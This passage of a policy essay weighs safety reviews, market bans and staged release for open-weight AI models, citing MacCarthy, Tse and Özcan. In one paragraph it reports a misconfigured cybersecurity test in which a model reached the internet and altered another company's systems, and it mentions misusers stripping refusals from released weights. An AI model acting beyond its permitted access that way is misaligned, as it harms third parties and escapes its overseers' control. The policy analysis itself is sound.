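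MacCarthy's argument is stronger when it concerns accidents. An outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which allowed Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy asks why that decision should excuse the new version from the same tests. A criminal might later remove the model's safeguards, but that possibility doesn't justify skipping the tests, because a business running the official version could still have such an accident.

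A more serious objection is that reviewing the official release could falsely reassure people about the copies with refusals removed, which misusers run. This is a good reason to also test a version without refusals, but not a reason to skip reviewing the official release.

Another objection is that the review can't cover the developers who matter most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that a voluntary framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. If only American developers took part, someone intent on misuse could switch to an unreviewed Chinese model. The review might then delay useful American models while preventing little misuse.

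MacCarthy would answer this by requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass a safety review before entering the American market, and by banning those that fail. Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that gun bans disarm only the innocent. He expects imposing the ban on hosting platforms and cloud companies would drive dangerous models underground, where most people would not look for them.

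Civitai's 2025 ban on certain image models gives some support to both sides, since copies survived elsewhere but were probably harder for newcomers to find. A ban on a dangerous language model would likely have a similar effect, reducing casual misuse much more than misuse by organised groups. It would also deprive legitimate users of the model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also publish a model gradually, which gives some protection even if its refusals don't last. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and other preparations. (Z.ai co-wrote the framework that presents this release as an example, so the account is not independent.)

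Until the weights are public, the developer can watch for abuse, fix problems and withdraw the model. During that time, security teams can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Those repairs continue to protect people after the weights are released, even if someone removes the refusals.

The length of the delay before the weights are released makes a large difference to how many flaws attackers can exploit. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week. After two weeks, roughly how long Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers could still exploit about 900 of the flaws. After 12 weeks, they could exploit about 540. Software companies also need time to get the repairs to their users.

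Staged release is less useful against dangers that defenders can't fix quickly. Twelve weeks is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and no software update stops a person from making fake sexual images of a classmate. Testers can still use the early stages to learn how dangerous the model is, especially if they examine a version without refusals.

A developer that releases a model in stages can also update its baseline between stages. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model before the developer releases its weights, the marginal risk of releasing them falls. But updating the baseline rewards developers for letting someone else go first, and the total risk has still risen. A developer should therefore compare its model with both the newest alternatives and those that existed when the staged release began.

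Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models in a "yellow zone", where the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards. Models in their "green zone" can have a full open release, while a model that crosses a red line should stay unpublished until the developer has reassessed it. Özcan and colleagues similarly want developers to open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Under either approach, the developer must be willing to keep the weights private if early tests go badly.
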